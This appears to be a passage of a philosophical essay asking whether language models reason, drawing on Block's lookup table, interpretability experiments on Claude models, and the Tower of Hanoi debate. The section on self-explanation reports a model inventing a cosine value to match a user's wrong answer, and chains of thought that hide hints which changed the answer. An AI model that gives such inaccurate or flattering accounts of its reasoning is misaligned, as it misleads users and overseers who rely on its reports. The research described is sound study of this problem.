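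The most obvious difficulty with the table is its size. Block replies that a definition of intelligence has to hold in every possible case, so a single imaginable exception refutes it. Dennett pressed him to amend the definition so that a system is intelligent if it replies sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work. Block points out that this amendment is a condition on the inner process, so anyone who accepts it has conceded that behaviour is not enough. He also doubts that the condition classifies systems correctly. If a system only has to postpone the explosion long enough to get through a conversation, some version of the table might qualify. Requiring it to avoid the explosion altogether might exclude people, since human thinking may also work only because its problems are short.

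Block is right that the table refutes the definition. But the table's size matters when behaviour is used as evidence, because no physical object could store 10⁷⁵⁰ replies. Anything that converses sensibly for an hour, on whatever subject the interrogator chooses, must therefore be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. So passing Turing's test can be good evidence of intelligence even though it doesn't define intelligence.

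### Whether arithmetic rules out a table

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* makes the bolder claim that no finite rulebook could pass a Turing test by looking up answers in a table. An interrogator can ask for the sum or product of any two whole numbers, so the table would need infinitely many entries.

That is true only if the test has no time limit. An interrogator who types five digits a second can enter only 18,000 in an hour, so the number of possible questions is finite. A finite table like Block's could hold all the answers. The article concedes that his challenge "appears to survive" for bounded conversations.

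Without a time limit, people fail too, because nobody lives long enough to hear a question with a trillion digits. One could reply that a person could handle it if she never tired, forgot or died. Block considered almost the same reply in 1981, and agreed that people probably have an unlimited capacity in this idealised sense and that his machine lacks it. But describing the idealisation means separating a person's way of calculating from her memory and her boredom, which already requires a theory about what goes on inside her.

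The article also proposes a measure, intelligence density, that separates tables from procedures. It is log N divided by C, where N is the number of independent outputs a system can give and C is the length in bits of the system's full description. A table of the 100 products of single digits takes about 700 bits, and log₂ 100 is about 6.6, so the table's density is about 0.01. A table covering every 100-word conversation in a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10⁴⁰⁰ entries and takes about 10⁴⁰³ bits, so its density is about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. A multiplication program stays the same length as the numbers get longer, so its density grows without limit. The article says that such a program "knows" multiplication.

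An electronic adder, by contrast, needs more gates for each extra digit, so according to the article it computes sums without knowing addition. This verdict is odd, because any physical computer running an addition program has limited memory and so can also only add numbers up to some length. But the adder and the computer are organised differently, and the measure is useful because it captures this difference. It therefore supports Block's view that the process matters.

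Language models are also too small to work by looking up answers in a table of 10⁴⁰³ bits. A model with ten billion adjustable numbers of 16 bits each takes up about 1.6 × 10¹¹ bits, so it cannot contain any appreciable part of such a table. It could still contain many memorised passages and rules of thumb, and researchers have to investigate how much of its performance depends on them.

### Changing the question

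One way to find out how a model produces its answers is to alter a familiar question slightly. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reviews a series of such tests on beliefs. In one classic story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and a child has to say what that person believes is inside. GPT-4, a model from 2023, did as well as people on many tests of this kind, but the tests were probably in its training data. Another researcher therefore asked an assistant who did not know the hypothesis to write forty new stories, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do.

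The psychologist Tomer Ullman then made the bag transparent, so that the person in the story could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, an earlier model, often still gave the answer that fitted the original story. Later researchers found that many such errors disappeared when the story stated that people can see what is in a transparent bag. So although the errors look like a memorised pattern, the models seem to have made them partly because they did not infer that the person could see the popcorn.

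Both sets of results come from old models and are now interesting mainly for their method. Rewording a question can rule out that the model is recalling it word for word, and a well-chosen change can show that the model relies on a shortcut. A right answer on such tests still has several possible explanations, so researchers have also looked inside the models.

### A board that nobody described

In an early study, *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares. They never gave it the rules or showed it a board, but it learned to make legal moves almost every time.

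They then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the first network's internal activity. The best probes were wrong about fewer than 2 per cent of squares. Similar probes for a network with random settings were wrong about a quarter. A probe can pick up information that a network contains but never uses, so Li and colleagues also changed the internal activity to represent a different board. The network's moves changed to suit the altered board.

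This was good evidence that training on sequences alone can produce an internal model of what the sequences describe. But Othello is a small game with exact rules, and the network had nothing else to learn. Evidence from large language models came later.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They asked it to complete the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. Or the words "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" might have appeared together so often in its training data that it skipped the middle step.

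The units of a language model are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated tasks. The researchers therefore trained a more readable network to imitate parts of the model. It has 30 million units, called features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject such as Texas or state capitals. The researchers traced how the features affected one another and found a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, as well as a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin.

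The readable network is only an imitation, so the researchers tested the path in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened too, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the Texas features changed little, and the model no longer answered with a capital. Finally, they replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California taken from a sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

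An association between Dallas and Austin alone could not explain that last result, because nothing associates Dallas with Sacramento. The model must have reached its answer through an intermediate state that could be replaced with another.

The same model seems to plan rhymes. Given a line ending in "grab it", it completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit", and features for "rabbit" were active before it wrote the first word of that line. Lindsey and colleagues found such advance activity in about half the poems they examined. They say their methods gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, so they show that these processes occur but not how common they are.

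### Swapping a spider for an ant

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured more systematically how often such middle steps determine an answer. They worked mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, another Anthropic model, with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. It works as follows:

1. For each piece of text, a model keeps a long list of numbers, h, which one layer of the network after another revises. The last layer's list gives the score of every possible next token.
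2. The researchers calculated how a small change to the list at a middle layer would change the final lists, both at that point in the text and later.
3. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts. The result is a grid of numbers, J, for each layer.
4. Multiplying a middle layer's list by J, and then turning the result into scores in the model's usual way, gives a ranking of words. These are the words that the list tends to make the model say, now or later.

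The lens computes softmax(W · norm(Jh)), where norm rescales the list, W is the grid the model uses to turn its final list into scores, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The averaging picks out what a pattern tends to make the model output in general, rather than what it leads to in one particular sentence.

The model completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The lens showed "spider" at the middle layers, although that word was in neither the sentence nor the answer. The researchers then measured how far the list pointed in the directions for "spider" and "ant", and swapped the two amounts, leaving the rest of the list unchanged. For example, 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant" would become 1 for "spider" and 5 for "ant". After the swap, the model completed the sentence with 6 instead of 8.

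To check whether the direction for "spider" contains some of the direction for "8", the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. Swapping the animal worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer, as one would expect if the model finds the animal first and then the number of legs.

The J-space is the part of a model's activity that the lens can describe with a few words. The table shows the results of the main swaps.

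| What the researchers swapped | How often the model gave the answer that fitted the swap |
|---|---|
| The unspoken middle step in 50 two-step questions | 54% (Haiku 4.5), 70% (Sonnet 4.5), 70% (Opus 4.5) |
| A country, month, animal or number in sixteen kinds of question | 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength |
| Only the J-space part of the middle step, in 90 two-step questions | 61% |
| Only the rest of the middle step, in the same questions | 28%, or 6% when the J-space could not change |

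The second row is especially relevant to Block's table. A single swap of "China" for "France" changed the answers to questions about the country's capital, language and continent. In a lookup table, each reply is a separate entry, so changing one leaves the others unchanged. The model instead has a state that many calculations can use, which is at least part of the richness Block was looking for.

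Nearly a third of the two-step swaps failed on the best models, and swaps of number words worked badly. Gurnee and colleagues found that a swap tended to fail when the lens had detected the original concept only weakly. The lens can name only concepts that have a single token, and it gives a list of words, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", without showing how they are related. The J-space also accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

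### Two routes to an answer

Much of what the model does bypasses the J-space. The researchers gave it passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its internal activity. When they asked it to name a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, its answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. So the model represented the language in two forms, one used for answering questions and another for writing.

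They then suppressed the strongest J-space activity altogether. The model could still judge whether sentences were grammatical, find answers in a passage and do well on a multiple-choice examination. With the heaviest suppression, its score on two-step questions fell to almost zero, and its analogies and summaries became worse than those of a smaller model. Anthropic's summary, that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", is broader than the results justify, since the multiple-choice examination also covers advanced subjects. The results support the narrower claim that the model depends on this activity when a question requires it to combine information on the spot.

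Anthropic's own staff carried out most of this research, on models whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. Outsiders have begun to check it, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. The name "global workspace" comes from a theory that information becomes conscious when many of the brain's processes can use it. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the scientists who developed that theory, comment on the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They had questioned one of the researchers while the report was still a draft, and it changed partly in response. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences, and a state can play a part in reasoning whether or not the model has them.

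### When a model explains itself

Language models can also describe how they reached an answer, but these descriptions are often wrong. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 plus 59 and traced the calculation. One path estimated the sum, and another worked out only its last digit, using the fact that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

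The school method would also have given 95, so the false description did not make the answer wrong. The model had learned from people's texts how people explain addition, and during training it had developed its own way of adding, which no text described.

A worse case involved the cosine of a large number, which the model could not calculate unaided. A user asked it to multiply the cosine by 5 and round the result down, and said they had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives exactly 4. Its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer. A reader commenting on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a blog post about the research, likens this to the rhymes, since in both cases the model picks the ending first and then finds steps that lead to it.

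Many models now write out a chain of thought before they answer, and a user may take it for a record of how the model reached its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this assumption in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. If a model changed its answer to the one in the hint, the hint had probably caused the change. On average, the chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek's R1.

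Those models are no longer current, and the questions were easy enough that the models could use the hint without writing anything down. When a problem needs many steps, the written steps are more likely to contribute to the answer. The suppression experiments support this, since suppressing the J-space harmed a model's answers to school mathematics problems much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once. Presumably the written working contained information the model would otherwise have had to keep track of internally. A chain of thought can therefore help to produce an answer and still leave out something that determined it.

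People also give inaccurate explanations of their own choices. In a well-known 1977 experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, and shoppers tended to choose the one furthest to the right. They explained their choices by the quality of the stockings, and none mentioned position. If reasoning required a correct account of one's own reasoning, much human thought would not count. Inaccurate explanations are a reason not to trust a model's explanations of itself, but they don't settle whether it reasons.

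### Puzzles with too many moves

Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the reasoning of such models breaks down as problems get longer. One of their four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 discs take 7 moves, 10 take 1,023 and 15 take 32,767.

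The models did well with a few discs and failed completely with more. Past a certain point, they wrote less reasoning as the puzzle got harder, although they had room to write more. Giving them the solution method in the prompt hardly helped. The Apple researchers concluded that the models had not learned to carry out general procedures reliably.

Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the tests were partly at fault. The models had to write out every move, and the longest solutions exceeded their output limit of 64,000 tokens. If each move takes ten tokens, a solution for 15 discs needs more than 320,000. Another puzzle asked how pairs of people could cross a river in a boat, with restrictions on who may be together. This puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the researchers counted the models' failure to solve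 it as a mistake. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs, they wrote one that worked.

The objection about unsolvable puzzles is correct. The objection about length explains less. At ten tokens a move, the final list of moves for 10 discs needs only about 10,000 tokens, and the models were already failing at that size, though their working also used tokens. They also failed on a river crossing with three pairs, which takes only eleven moves. A model might have memorised Lawsen's program, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses.

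The models of 2025 were nonetheless unreliable at carrying out long procedures step by step. But a person who understood the method perfectly would probably also fail to write out 1,023 moves without a mistake. If someone can state a rule but slips in applying it, she has made an error of execution, which is weak evidence that she cannot reason.

### Problems that no text had solved

Results in mathematics are hard to explain if language models only repeat reasoning they have seen. Keller and Eisenmann note that language models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Its organisers set new problems every year in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory.

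Such a score is strong evidence of ability if somebody has checked the proofs. A computer can check proofs written in a formal language. Keller and Eisenmann also describe AlphaProof, a training method that produced models able to reason in formal mathematics at the silver-medal standard. Like the shape-matching device, a proof checker accepts a step only if it has the right form. If the checker is sound, any proof it accepts is valid, however the model arrived at it. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. An unchecked proof may contain errors, so the number of proofs a model writes is poor evidence of how well it reasons.

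The solution to a new problem cannot be a stored reply. The model might have found it by trying many familiar techniques until one worked, as mathematicians also do. Choosing which technique to try is the control problem, which Haugeland thought soundness left unsolved. A machine that regularly proves things it has not seen proved has some way of making that choice, even if nobody can yet say what it is.

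### Which accounts of reasoning gain support

The experiments most clearly support functionalist accounts, which hold that a system reasons if its inner states have the right causes and effects. In the question about webs, the description of the animal produces a state that leads to the number of legs. When researchers replace that state, the number changes. A functionalist would expect much the same of someone who thinks "that's a spider, so it has eight". The results also fit Block's 1981 position that some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent, while others are not because the causal relations among their states do not match those among a person's mental states.

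The evidence suggests that a language model does more than recall remembered phrases. Recall still plays a part, since the shortcut from Dallas to Austin operated alongside the two-step path. Keller and Eisenmann argue that people misunderstand what training can produce when they infer mere memorisation from the simple task of predicting the next word. The swaps support this argument because they test what the trained network does rather than what its training rewarded.

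Boghossian's taking condition requires more than these experiments show. None of them identifies a state that represents the premises as supporting the conclusion, and swapping "spider" for "ant" shows only that the conclusion depends on the middle step. The lens also can't establish what the middle step is about. It finds the direction for "spider" by its effect on the word "spider", so it would give the same result whether the middle step represented spiders or, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say, only a pattern in text.

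Searle could accept all these findings, because the researchers describe lists of numbers, the rules that change them and the words that come out, which are all syntax in his sense. The swaps weaken his claim that a program's structure exists only for an observer, since the answer changes from 8 to 6 whatever anyone calls the state in between. But his claim that no such structure is enough for understanding doesn't depend on what researchers find in a machine. He had already granted the machine perfect answers and, in the brain simulator case, the same pattern of activity as a Chinese speaker's neurons.

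The man in the room could carry out the experiment himself. With the model's numbers in his rulebook, he would work through the arithmetic to a certain layer, swap two amounts as instructed, continue the arithmetic, and send out the Chinese character for six instead of the one for eight. He would not know that the question was about legs. A functionalist will reply that we should not look for understanding in the man, and that the state he altered played the role that a thought about spiders plays in a person. Functionalists and Searle disagreed about whether playing that role is enough before anyone had looked inside a language model.
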